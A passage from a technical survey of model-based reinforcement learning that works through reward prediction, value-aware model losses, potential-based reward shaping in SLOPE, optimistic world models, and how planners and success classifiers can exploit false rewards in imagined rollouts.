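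In a second, more direct comparison, Ye and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of Pong with a half-trained agent, then trained both kinds of model on the same part of the recordings. The per-step model had a lower loss on the training data, but the value-prefix model had a much lower loss on held-out data when they rolled the model forward five steps. This suggests that the per-step model had memorised when points were lost.

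The two losses are computed on different targets, but this should make the value prefix's loss higher. A single reward at a random point in five steps gives one nonzero per-step target but an average of three nonzero running totals, so a model that always predicted zero would have a higher loss on the totals.

When Ye and colleagues trained with more data, the value prefix helped early in training but less later. This makes sense if it mainly helps the model learn from few examples.

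### What later agents do

It is unclear how much of this design remains in EfficientZero's successors. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the agent to continuous control and outperformed DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. Its main text describes a model that predicts a reward at each step, but it describes the original EfficientZero the same way, so the description may be simplified.

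They also propose value targets that average the search's estimates, which include predicted rewards. The aim is to avoid learning from rewards that an outdated policy collected. But if the reward model fails to predict a reward, these targets omit it too, whereas EfficientZero's original targets start with several real rewards.

UniZero, another successor to MuZero, predicts the immediate reward at each step, according to the loss in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025). *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trains a 16-million-parameter descendant of EfficientZero to control simulated humanoids, but its experiments test other components, such as task embeddings and separate replay for each task. The 2021 experiments therefore still seem to be the main evidence for predicting summed rewards.

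### Dreamer 4's multi-step reward prediction

Dreamer 4 predicts several rewards at once but doesn't add them up. From its internal state $h_t$, the reward model predicts the current reward and the next eight, with a separate output layer for each distance. The loss is

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{8}\ln p(r_{t+n}\mid h_t).$$

Hafner and colleagues borrowed this method from language models that learn to predict the next several words at once. It uses each recorded reward as a training target up to nine times. It also encourages the network to detect signs that an event is approaching, at least over short times. Their Minecraft recordings run at 20 frames per second, so eight steps last 0.4 seconds.

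Adding up Dreamer 4's nine reward predictions would not give a value prefix that a planner could use, because the reward model isn't given the coming actions. Its predictions for later steps reflect what players usually did next in the recordings. A player about to chop a tree and one about to turn away would get the same predictions if their situations looked the same so far. EfficientZero's LSTM, by contrast, takes as input latent states that depend on the actions the search is considering. In imagined rollouts, Dreamer 4 uses one reward per step, so the extra predictions seem to serve mainly as additional training for the network.

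Nobody appears to have measured how much it helps to predict more than the current reward. Training in imagination raised Dreamer 4's success rate at making an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, so its predicted rewards were good enough to be useful, but Hafner and colleagues did not test a version that predicts only the current reward. Half of their training sequences also showed a player completing one of the tasks, which may have helped the model learn rare rewards.

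Hansen and Wang kept the eight-step reward prediction in their reproduction of Dreamer 4. On ten tasks the model had not trained on, planning with it scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.118 for random actions. This score depends on both the predicted rewards and the dynamics, so it doesn't isolate the reward model either.

### Learning the model from its value predictions

MuZero also trains its world model to predict returns. It has no decoder, so its latent states need only contain what the agent uses to predict rewards, values and the policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that such a model generalises poorly to policies it wasn't trained on. MuZero's policy network partly makes up for this by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

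The value part of the loss compares an imagined state with a real one. Starting from a recorded state, the model predicts the next latent state $\hat s_{t+1}$, and the critic estimates its value. The target comes from the recording, and in the one-step version the loss is

$$\left(v(\hat s_{t+1}) - \left[r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_{\text{target}}(s_{t+2})\right]\right)^2,$$

where $v_{\text{target}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. This loss trains the model and the critic together. In a deterministic environment, an accurate model predicts the state that actually followed. If the environment is random and the model samples its predictions, the imagined and recorded outcomes can differ, and the loss then compares the value of one outcome with the return from another. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, proved that this biases the critic even when the model is perfect.

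For example, suppose an action leads to state A, worth 10, with probability 0.7, and otherwise to state B, worth 0. The action is worth 7. A perfect model samples A and B at the right rates, but its samples are independent of what happened in the recording. Whichever state it samples, the recorded outcome is A 70% of the time, so the average target is 7. The critic therefore learns that both states are worth 7. The value of the original action is still right, but if the agent later has to choose between going straight to A and an option worth 8, it will wrongly choose the latter.

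The same can happen to a reward model that trains on predicted latent states. If the dynamics model samples those states, a sampled state may represent a different outcome from the one that produced the recorded reward. With rewards of 10 in A and 0 in B, the reward model would learn to predict 7 in both, which is right on average but doesn't distinguish the rewarded outcome from the unrewarded one. DreamerV3 avoids this because its reward model trains only on the encoder's states.

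### Correcting an uncalibrated loss

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an uncalibrated loss can also train the model itself to be wrong, even with unlimited data. A loss is calibrated if minimising it also minimises the error the developer cares about, which here is the difference between the expected value in the model and in the environment.

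To see how, suppose the critic already has the correct values of 10 and 0, and the model only has to learn the probability $p$ of A. When the imagined and recorded outcomes differ, the squared error is 100. The expected loss is therefore

$$100\left[0.3\,p + 0.7\,(1-p)\right] = 70 - 40p.$$

At the true probability of 0.7, the loss is 42, but at $p = 1$ it is only 30. The model therefore learns that the action always leads to A, and the agent values the action at 10 instead of 7. Splitting the loss into three parts shows why:

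$$70 - 40p = (10p-7)^2 + 100\,p\,(1-p) + 21.$$

The squared term is the error the developer wants to minimise. The constant 21 comes from the environment's randomness, which the model can't change. The term $100p(1-p)$ is the variance of the model's samples, and it is zero if the model always predicts the same outcome. Voelcker and colleagues subtract this variance from the loss, which leaves $(10p-7)^2 + 21$. This is lowest at the correct probability of 0.7.

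The agent can estimate the variance by sampling several next states from its own model. With $k$ samples, the loss uses their average value, so the unwanted term shrinks to $1/k$ of the variance. The formula in the paper subtracts

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v_i - \bar v)^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the critic's value for sample $i$ and $\bar v$ is the average. On average, this is exactly the right amount for two samples but too much for more. With four samples, the model in the example would learn a probability of 0.63. Dividing by $k(k-1)$ instead of $k$ solves the problem for any number of samples.

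The correction isn't enough to train the critic, because it only makes the average value over the imagined outcomes correct. Valuing both A and B at 7 does this as well as valuing them at 10 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model. They train the critic with ordinary temporal-difference learning, in which each state's target comes from what followed that state.

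### When one predicted state is enough

A model that doesn't sample avoids this bias. MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC compute a single next latent state, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that this can be enough to predict values one step ahead, even in a random environment. In the example, the model needs to predict a latent state that the critic values at 7. If the possible states form a connected space and the value changes continuously across it, such a state exists somewhere between A and B.

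The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will find it. The predicted state may also be a poor basis for choosing the next action, because it doesn't show whether the agent will be in A or B.

Additional losses can make a suitable model harder to learn. Many agents train the predicted latent state to match the encoder's next state, as EfficientZero does with its consistency loss. With squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible latent states. Suppose the encoder represents A as 1 and B as 0, and A occurs with probability 0.7, so the average is 0.7. If the critic values a state $z$ at $10z^2$, it is right about A and B but values the average at 4.9, while the expected value is 7. The consistency loss and the value loss agree only if the critic is linear in the latent state.

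Stochastic MuZero, which Murphy describes as an extension for games such as backgammon and 2048, represents chance explicitly. But Voelcker and colleagues point out that it doesn't adjust the loss to account for chance.

Experiments show that the choice of loss matters, though the reason isn't always clear. In 2023, Voelcker and colleagues added increasing noise to the actions of a simulated running humanoid. With the most noise, an agent using the MuZero loss did no better than a baseline without a value loss. The performance of an alternative that used its value loss only to train the model fell less. They attribute the difference to the bias in MuZero's loss. This explanation is doubtful, because their model follows TD-MPC's deterministic design, and they found no such bias for deterministic models in their 2025 analysis.

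The 2025 experiments test the correction more directly. On 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was almost deterministic. The uncorrected loss failed even in deterministic environments when it also trained the critic, because the models started out very random. Voelcker and colleagues gave the agents the true reward function in this test, so the results don't show how the correction interacts with reward errors.

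They then tested seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved agents whose loss trained both the model and the critic, but deterministic models performed best overall. On the dog tasks, the correction mattered less. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones there, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that random predictions make it harder for the critic to exploit the model's errors. These tasks have dense rewards, so a developer whose agent faces rare, random bonuses would need to compare the two kinds of model.

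## Replacing a sparse reward with a shaped one

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can fail to help a planner choose between plans. Suppose the only reward is at a goal 20 steps away and the planner looks three steps ahead. No plan reaches the reward, so the model correctly predicts zero for all of them. The remedies described so far help a model that misses rewards, but here the developer has to change the reward itself so that it also reflects progress towards the goal.

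A developer can tell the two failures apart with recorded episodes. If the predictions around rewarded events add up to the right total, but candidate plans from earlier states all have nearly the same score, the reward model isn't missing the rewards.

### When every plan scores the same

In each round, TD-MPC2's planner moves the mean of its sampling distribution to a weighted average of the actions $a_i$ in the $k$ plans with the highest scores $J_i$:

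$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\kappa J_i}\, a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\kappa J_i}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the best plans dominate. As *SLOPE* points out, equal scores make the weights equal and the choice of the "best" plans arbitrary, so the new mean is an average of random noise.

For example, suppose the action is one number, and positive values move the robot towards the goal. The planner draws 512 actions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps 64 of them. If the scores correctly favour forward movement, the mean rises to about 1.65. If all scores are equal, the mean typically moves by 0.125, and is as likely to move backwards as forwards.

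The critic should prevent this, because each plan's score includes the critic's value at the end of the plan. At a discount of 0.95, which *SLOPE* uses in simulation, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away is worth 0.377. A plan that gets three steps closer scores 0.377, and one that stays put scores 0.324. The planner therefore fails only while the critic is flat too, before the agent has found the reward often enough to learn from it.

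### Potential-based shaping

The obvious fix for a sparse reward is a bonus for progress, but the agent can learn to collect the bonus repeatedly without completing the task. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to keep touching it instead of trying to win. The same can happen in a corridor where reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and every step towards the goal earns a bonus of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, walking to the goal from two steps away is worth 1.34, but stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth 2.05.

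Potential-based shaping, which Lee and colleagues used to justify smoothing, takes the bonus back when the agent retreats. With a function $\Phi$ of the state as the potential, the shaped reward is

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem states that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any bounded $\Phi$. The proof adds up the extra terms along a trajectory. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first:

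$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

All policies lose the same amount from a given starting state, so their order stays the same.

In the corridor, a natural potential is the optimal value, which is $0.95^{d-1}$ at $d$ steps from the goal. The table shows the shaped rewards.

| Steps to goal | Potential | Step towards the goal | Stay | Step away |
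|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.857 | 0 | −0.043 | −0.084 |
| 3 | 0.903 | 0 | −0.045 | −0.088 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0 | −0.048 | −0.093 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.098 |

The original reward is zero everywhere except on the last step. The shaped reward penalises every wrong step immediately, so even a planner that looks one step ahead without a critic can choose the right steps. The last step earns 0 because the potential has to be zero once the episode ends, and its drop from 1 to 0 cancels the original reward.

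### How SLOPE builds the potential

The optimal value makes a good potential, but an agent that knew it would already have solved the task. *SLOPE* uses the agent's current estimate instead. In its main version, built on TD-MPC2, it changes training in three ways:

1. It takes the potential from the target network, a copy of the critic that follows it slowly: $\Phi(s) = \eta \max_a \bar Q(s,a)$, with $\eta = 1$.
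2. For each recorded step, it adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the recorded reward. Both the reward model and the critic train on the result.
3. It weights the critic's loss by 0.55 when the estimate is below its target and by 0.45 when it is above.

The unequal weights make the critic optimistic. If a state leads to a reward of 1 with probability $p$, and otherwise to nothing, the estimate that minimises the loss is

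$$\frac{0.55\,p}{0.55\,p + 0.45\,(1-p)}.$$

This multiplies the odds of success by 1.22, so a 10% chance becomes 12%. The bias compounds over a chain of uncertain steps. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, the true chance of completing them all is 35%, but the critic learns 42%. *SLOPE* inaccurately describes the result as an upper quantile of the return. The 55% quantile of a reward that comes 10% of the time is zero, so a critic that learned that quantile would predict zero.

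SLOPE's sampling may add more optimism than its loss does. Like MoDem, it draws half of each batch from a set of demonstrations, but it also adds the agent's own successful episodes to that set. If 5% of the ordinary replay data comes from successful episodes, this raises their share of each batch to 52.5% and multiplies the odds of sampling from one by 21. Oversampling successes inflates the estimate wherever the same latent state can lead to success or failure.

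It is less obvious why shaping should help the planner. With shaped rewards, an exact critic learns $V - \Phi$, and the score of a plan becomes

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h \tilde r_h + \gamma^H\big(V(s_H)-\Phi(s_H)\big) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r_h + \gamma^H V(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The last term is the same for every plan from the current state, so exact shaping would not change how the plans rank. Any benefit has to come from how the networks learn. *SLOPE* suggests that a reward target that varies at every step also gives the encoder and the latent dynamics a training signal. Another possibility is that the reward model learns small local differences more accurately than the critic does.

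After shaping, the reward model no longer predicts the environment's reward, so developers have to add the potential difference to the recorded rewards before comparing them with the model's predictions.

The DreamerV3 version avoids this complication because its reward model is still trained to predict the environment's reward. SLOPE adds the potential difference to the predicted rewards only when it computes the critic's targets in imagined rollouts. But if the reward model misses a reward in those rollouts, the critic may never learn that the rewarded event is valuable, and the potential will then be flat around that event too. This problem affects the TD-MPC2 version less because its critic learns from recorded rewards.

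### Why the guarantee needs a fixed potential

The theorem compares policies under a single potential, but SLOPE's potential changes as the critic learns. The theorem therefore guarantees only that, for each fixed snapshot of the target network, the optimal policies under the shaped reward are those of the original task. It doesn't show that training converges as the snapshots change.

In an extreme case, the potential would never settle. Suppose the critic learned the exact values under each snapshot of the potential, and the agent then copied the critic straight into the potential. The potential starts at 0, so the critic first learns the optimal value $V^*$. After the copy, the critic learns $V^* - V^* = 0$, the next copy resets the potential to 0, and the cycle repeats. If the potential instead moves only 1% of the way towards the critic each time, it settles at $V^*/2$. In the corridor,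 the last step then earns 0.5, and the penalties for wrong steps are half those in the table.

SLOPE takes its moving potential from *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025), which proves convergence only for positive $\eta$ below $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. That bound is 0.026 at SLOPE's discount, and SLOPE uses a value about 40 times larger. Values above the bound still worked in the paper's tests. With a model-free agent on 40 Atari games, the best setting was around $\eta = 2$, and the median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance.

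Another result from Adamczyk and colleagues helps explain why. When an agent learns state values in small steps, this kind of shaping is equivalent to dividing all rewards by $1+\eta$ and multiplying the learning rate by $1+\eta$, which is harmless if the steps stay small. For action values, they show that the differences between actions keep their full size while the state values shrink. At $\eta = 1$, these differences are twice as large relative to the values the critic has to learn, which may make the choice between actions easier to get right.

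### What SLOPE achieved

The main comparison in *SLOPE* uses five robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill3 simulator, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg into a hole. The agents see camera images and receive a reward of 1 only for completing the task. Each method ran five times per task, for 500,000 steps.

| Agent | Demonstrations | Shaping and optimism | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | No | No | 0% |
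| MoDem | Yes | No | 55% |
| SLOPE | Yes | Yes | 92% |

The MoDem agent here is TD-MPC2 with demonstrations, so the demonstrations account for the first 55 points and SLOPE's additions for the other 37. Those additions include shaping, optimism, the enlarged demonstration buffer, and a planner that starts from the learned policy's actions. Removing the last two lowered success only slightly.

*SLOPE* also tested shaping and optimism separately on the peg task and a pick-and-place task. Shaping alone improved greatly on MoDem and did better than optimism alone. Adding optimism to shaping raised the final success rate on the peg task, but on pick-and-place it mainly made learning faster. Three standard exploration bonuses, which reward novelty or disagreement between the agent's networks, did worse than MoDem on the peg task, where SLOPE reached about 90% success. Inserting a peg requires precise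 movements, and most unfamiliar states nearby are useless.

Performance fell when $\eta$ rose above 1. *SLOPE* attributes the drop to strong shaping overshadowing the task reward, but a fixed potential of any size leaves the best policy unchanged. More likely, a larger $\eta$ multiplies the errors in the potential or makes learning less stable.

Even with its optimism switched off, SLOPE learned faster than TD-MPC2 on nearly all of the eight movement tasks with dense rewards. The reward in those tasks isn't flat, so at least some of the benefit of shaping comes from something other than replacing a flat reward.

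The real-robot trials used an arm with two cameras and about an hour of training per task. A person stepped in when the robot went wrong and judged when it had succeeded. The table gives the success rates over 20 test attempts.

| Task | Demonstrations | SAC (soft actor-critic) | MoDem | SLOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 1 | 45% | 65% | 100% |
| Push a cube | 1 | 0% | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a cube | 10 | 0% | 35% | 65% |

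Over the 20 attempts, SLOPE's advantage over MoDem on pushing is too large to attribute to chance. On grasping, a gap at least as large as 13 successes to 7 would arise about 11% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The attempts also don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the robot again.

### Which gains depend on demonstrations

The 92% depends on between 5 and 100 demonstrations per task. *MoDem* (2023) had already found that a handful of demonstrations can make learning much faster, though not if the agent merely adds them to its recorded experience. In SLOPE, demonstrations also give the critic successes from which to build a potential. SLOPE's simulated demonstrations came from a TD-MPC2 agent trained with dense rewards and full knowledge of the simulator's state. For a new task without a dense reward, people would have to provide them,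 as they did for the real robot.

SLOPE was also tested without demonstrations. On fully sparse tasks it learned from scratch, while TD-MPC2 stayed near zero. On two HumanoidBench tasks, it earned more reward than TD-MPC2 after two million steps. The gain was large when the simulated humanoid had to clear hurdles and moderate when it had to get through a maze. Adding SLOPE to DreamerV3 moderately raised the average score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its rare rewards.

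These runs don't show that shaping can help an agent find its first reward. Until the agent receives one, the critic's targets are all zero, so the potential is zero too once the critic has fitted them. Optimism doesn't help either, since there are no successes to overweight. In a small grid world, *SLOPE* shows the shaped reward spreading outwards from the goal during training. In the runs that worked, the agent must have reached some reward by chance, or the task must have had easier rewards along the way. On hurdles, for example, agents usually learn to run forwards but not to jump.

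### Hand-defined stages

If a person can divide the task into stages, the agent's guidance doesn't have to come only from rare successes. *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents DEMO3, which also builds on TD-MPC2 and demonstrations. For stacking cubes, the simulator signals when the robot has grasped the first cube, when that cube is above the second, and when it rests on top.

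DEMO3 trains a small classifier for each stage to tell whether an episode will go on to a later stage. The label comes from the highest stage that the recorded episode reached afterwards. In a state at stage $k$, the reward model's target is

$$\tilde r = k + \beta \tanh\big(\delta_k(s)\big), \qquad \beta \le \tfrac{1}{3},$$

where $\delta_k$ is the classifier's output. Rewards within a stage vary by at most a third in either direction, so a state in a later stage always pays more than one in an earlier stage.

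This shaped reward is not potential-based, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy. The design relies on the agent continuing to collect rewards after it succeeds. If success ended the episode, the agent could earn a return of about 40 (with a discount factor of 0.95) by holding the cube above the other one forever, but only a single reward of 3 by putting it down. López Escoriza and colleagues avoid this problem by treating tasks as endless.

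On the same five ManiSkill3 tasks, DEMO3 succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the original MoDem. On the two hardest tasks, two stages worked nearly as well as a hand-designed dense reward. But DEMO3 depends on the stages. In *SLOPE*'s rerun, it scored 74% with stages and 54.8% without them, about the same as MoDem. On the real arm, DEMO3 matched SLOPE at pressing the button but succeeded only 15% of the time at pushing the cube and 20% at grasping it.

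The classifiers also change while the policy learns from them. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration and Stable Planning for Sparse-Reward Manipulation from Limited Demonstrations* (2026) describes this as a moving target that makes errors in the world model more harmful. Its method, QUEST, uses an ensemble of dynamics models to judge when to explore, and replays rare stage transitions more often. QUEST beat earlier methods by an average of 17% over 16 tasks, with 10 demonstrations per task.

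### Biasing the dynamics towards reward

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, leave the reward alone and make the latent dynamics optimistic. Errors about actions that the agent never tries can otherwise go uncorrected, just as missed rewards can. To counter this, they add a term to the world model's loss:

$$-\alpha\sum_{\ell} A_\ell \,\ln p(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell, a_\ell).$$

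The sum runs over an imagined rollout, and $A_\ell$ is the amount by which the return exceeds the critic's estimate. The term makes outcomes with positive $A_\ell$ more likely in later rollouts, much as actor training does for actions. A second term keeps the predictions varied.

The classical theory behind this method guarantees convergence to an optimal policy if $\alpha$ shrinks to zero more slowly than $1/t$. Mete and colleagues keep $\alpha$ constant at 0.0001, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The agent did badly when $\alpha$ was 0.1.

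The method raised DreamerV3's average score on Atari 100K from 97% to 153% of human performance, but two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97% of that gain. In Krull, the average score over ten runs doubled while the median score fell, so a few unusually high-scoring runs must have produced the increase. Across all 26 games, the average score rose in 14, fell in 11 and stayed at zero in Freeway.

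Scores on sparse-reward tasks improved modestly. In Private Eye, the average score rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median stayed at 100. A human scores about 69,600. On a sparse version of Acrobot Swingup, the score rose from 8 to 35 out of 1,000 when the agent received the physical state and from 14 to 39 when it received camera images. On Cartpole Swingup Sparse, where DreamerV3 already did well, the score rose from 664 to 747 with the physical state and from 752 to 796 with images.

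### How deliberate optimism can create false rewards

An optimistic agent expects some rewards that it won't get. These mistaken expectations are useful when the agent checks and learns that the rewards aren't there, but each method carries its own risk of false rewards.

In SLOPE, when the potential overestimates a state, the step into that state looks rewarding. The potential also limits the damage, because each step spent there brings a small penalty, and over an endless rollout the penalties cancel the gain. With smoothing, by contrast, a robot that waits next to the bin can collect predicted reward on every step. A short plan in SLOPE can still go wrong because it ends before the penalties cancel the gain. If the potential overestimates a dead end by 1, a three-step plan that enters it and stays gains 0.86 in predicted rewards, and the agent avoids the dead end only if the critic has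 learned to subtract the same amount.

SLOPE guards against this by using the lowest estimate from its ensemble of critics for the next state and the average for the current one. This breaks the exact cancellation that the theorem requires. If the lowest estimate is 0.01 below the average everywhere, an endless rollout loses 0.19 in total. The loss is larger where the critics disagree, so in practice it penalizes uncertain states and partly offsets the optimism. *SLOPE* still warns that its optimism could lead an agent into hazardous places it has never visited.

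With optimistic dynamics, the predicted reward can be false even when the reward model is right about every state it receives, because the rewarded event would not have happened. The bias also reinforces the reward model's existing errors, because rollouts that reach a latent state with a falsely predicted reward have high returns, and the added loss makes the dynamics lead there more often.

An $\alpha$ of 0.0001 would be too small to matter if the ordinary dynamics loss always opposed it, but DreamerV3 doesn't penalize mismatches of up to 1 nat. If everything else is predictable, the predicted probability of a yes-or-no event can therefore be anywhere from 37% to 63% without penalty. A small, steady push could raise it to 63%, even if the event happens only 20% of the time. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens in practice.

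New experience can correct all these errors if the agent can safely try what it expects to be rewarding. Dreamer 4 collects no new experience during training, so deliberate optimism suits it poorly.

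## Limiting false rewards in imagined rollouts

An agent can encounter false rewards even without optimistic training, which adds them on purpose. A planner searches for the plans with the highest predicted return, and some plans score highly only because the model overestimates their return. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to choose an overestimated one.

### Why search favours overestimated plans

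Suppose a planner has one good plan, which the model correctly values at 1, and many useless plans, whose true value is 0. The model's errors on the useless plans are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Useless plans | Chance that one of them looks best | Average predicted value of the best-looking one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.25 |
| 512 | Over 99.9% | 1.52 |

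TD-MPC2 draws 512 plans in each round. Overestimates and underestimates of reward don't cancel across these plans the way they can for a fixed policy, because the planner discards the plans that the model undervalues.

The table exaggerates the problem for ordinary errors, because similar plans tend to have similar errors, so 512 plans have fewer than 512 independent errors. When rewards are sparse, though, a plan that reaches one large false reward can outrank every plan that doesn't. Training a policy on imagined rollouts has the same effect more gradually, because each update makes highly scored actions more likely.

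### When a world model can be exploited

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition of the problem. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the environment, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then increases the agent's return in imagination but decreases it in the environment. Whether a model is exploitable depends only on how it ranks policies, so its predicted returns can be badly wrong without making it exploitable.

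The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. A set is large enough if it contains some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's. On such a set, a wrong model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does. The only other exceptions are trivial cases in which the model or the environment gives every policy the same value.

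The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. The predicted return and the real return each have a direction of change in which they rise fastest. If those directions differ, some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, so the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two returns rank all policies the same way. Most of the proof is devoted to this last step, which relies on the return being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so that agreement in one region extends to the rest.

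The definition concerns errors in the transitions, but the same proof covers a wrong reward function with correct transitions. Skalse and colleagues proved that case in 2022, under the name reward hacking. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem. For a finite set of policies, under mild conditions, at least one wrong reward function never reverses the ranking, but a learned reward model need not have this property. This guarantee can fail for wrong transitions.

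#### The safe horizon

This definition counts any reversal, however small, even between two policies that no agent would seriously consider. The paper therefore also defines a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and counts a reversal only if both returns differ by more than $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

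Here $\delta$ is the largest probability that the model gives to the wrong next states. The left side is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The right side is the longest safe horizon at the chosen tolerance, which the paper derives from Lobel and Parr's bound. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

If the model misplaces 1% of the probability and the tolerance is one full reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. At a discount of 0.997, the same tolerance would let the model misplace only about 1/110,000 of the probability. Raising the tolerance to 33, a tenth of the largest possible return, would raise that limit to only 0.03%.

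The formula assumes correct rewards, but the simulation lemma gives a similar condition for reward errors alone. If every predicted reward is within $e$ of the true one, rollouts are safe for up to $\varepsilon/e$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A reward model that predicts even one false reward of 1 has $e = 1$, so with a tolerance of 1 the condition guarantees safety for only one step. The theory also covers only environments with finitely many states. For a sparse-reward agent that works from images, it explains why false rewards are dangerous but doesn't provide a useful limit on rollout length.

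### Success classifiers as reward models

The problem of false rewards is especially clear in recent work on robots, where a policy trains on imagined attempts. A world model generates a video of each attempt, and a success classifier supplies the only reward, which is 1 for success or 0 for failure. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements.

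A false reward arises when either the classifier mistakes a failed attempt for a success or the world model shows a success that would not have happened. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a robot has to fit a square piece onto a peg with 5 mm of clearance. The generated video is accurate almost to the end but does not show the piece getting stuck.

Zhu and colleagues train their classifier on eight-frame clips from real attempts. The last clip of each successful attempt is a positive example. Negative examples come from failed attempts and from earlier parts of successful ones, at least eight frames before the end. Since negative clips are far more common than positive ones, each training batch contains equal numbers of the two.

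Balancing inflates the predicted probabilities, as oversampling does. If only one clip in 300 is positive, an output of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.3%. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore be arbitrary, and Zhu and colleagues choose the threshold in validation experiments instead. To judge an imagined attempt, they slide the eight-frame window along the video and count the attempt as a success if any clip exceeds the threshold.

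The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of successes it finds with the share of its predicted successes that are real, was above 0.95 on every task. Using 128 real attempts per task to fine-tune the world model and train the classifier, the method raised average success on four simulated tasks from 33.6% to 47.1%. With 1,280 attempts per task, it reached 57.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best competing method. These results don't isolate the classifier's contribution, since the methods also differ in many other ways.

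#### How one false success can dominate an update

*WMPO* trains the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes false rewards more harmful than the F1 score suggests. The agent imagines eight attempts from the same starting position, and the update gives each attempt the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If the classifier labels all eight attempts as successes or all eight as failures, the agent discards the group because there is nothing to compare. If the policy always fails from a difficult starting position, a perfect classifier would cause every group from that position to be discarded. But if the classifier wrongly accepts 2% of failures, the agent keeps about 15% of these groups, each containing at least one false success. A single false success among eight attempts gets a weight of +2.65, while each of the others gets −0.38, so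 the policy learns to imitate the failure that the classifier wrongly accepted.

To limit false rewards, a developer can consider five choices in turn: the threshold, the rollout length, whether to stop at a predicted success, a penalty for uncertainty, and fresh real data. The first three are usually easy to change.

### Raising the threshold

The first choice is how confident the classifier must be before it gives a reward. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general vision-language model on labelled robot attempts and used it as the classifier. It predicts from 16 frames whether the robot completed the task. They found its direct yes-or-no answers too optimistic, so they accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared both rules with human labels on 40 attempts (22 successes and 18 failures).

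| | Direct yes or no | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes missed | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted (false rewards) | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |

A stricter threshold raised the share of accepted attempts that were real successes from 65% to 83%, but lowered the share of real successes that the classifier found from 68% to 45%. Because a stricter threshold can only remove accepted attempts, a drop in false rewards is not surprising, and the more useful test is whether it removes a larger share of the false successes than of the real ones. It removed six of the eight false successes and five of the 15 real ones. That is encouraging, but with so few attempts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

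The share of accepted attempts that are real successes also depends on how often the policy succeeds. On the hardest task, drawing a circle, Guo and colleagues' initial policy succeeded 22% of the time. If the classifier's error rates were the same on this task, only 54% of the accepted attempts would be real successes, even with the stricter threshold. Developers should therefore check the threshold at the current policy's success rate, particularly early in training.

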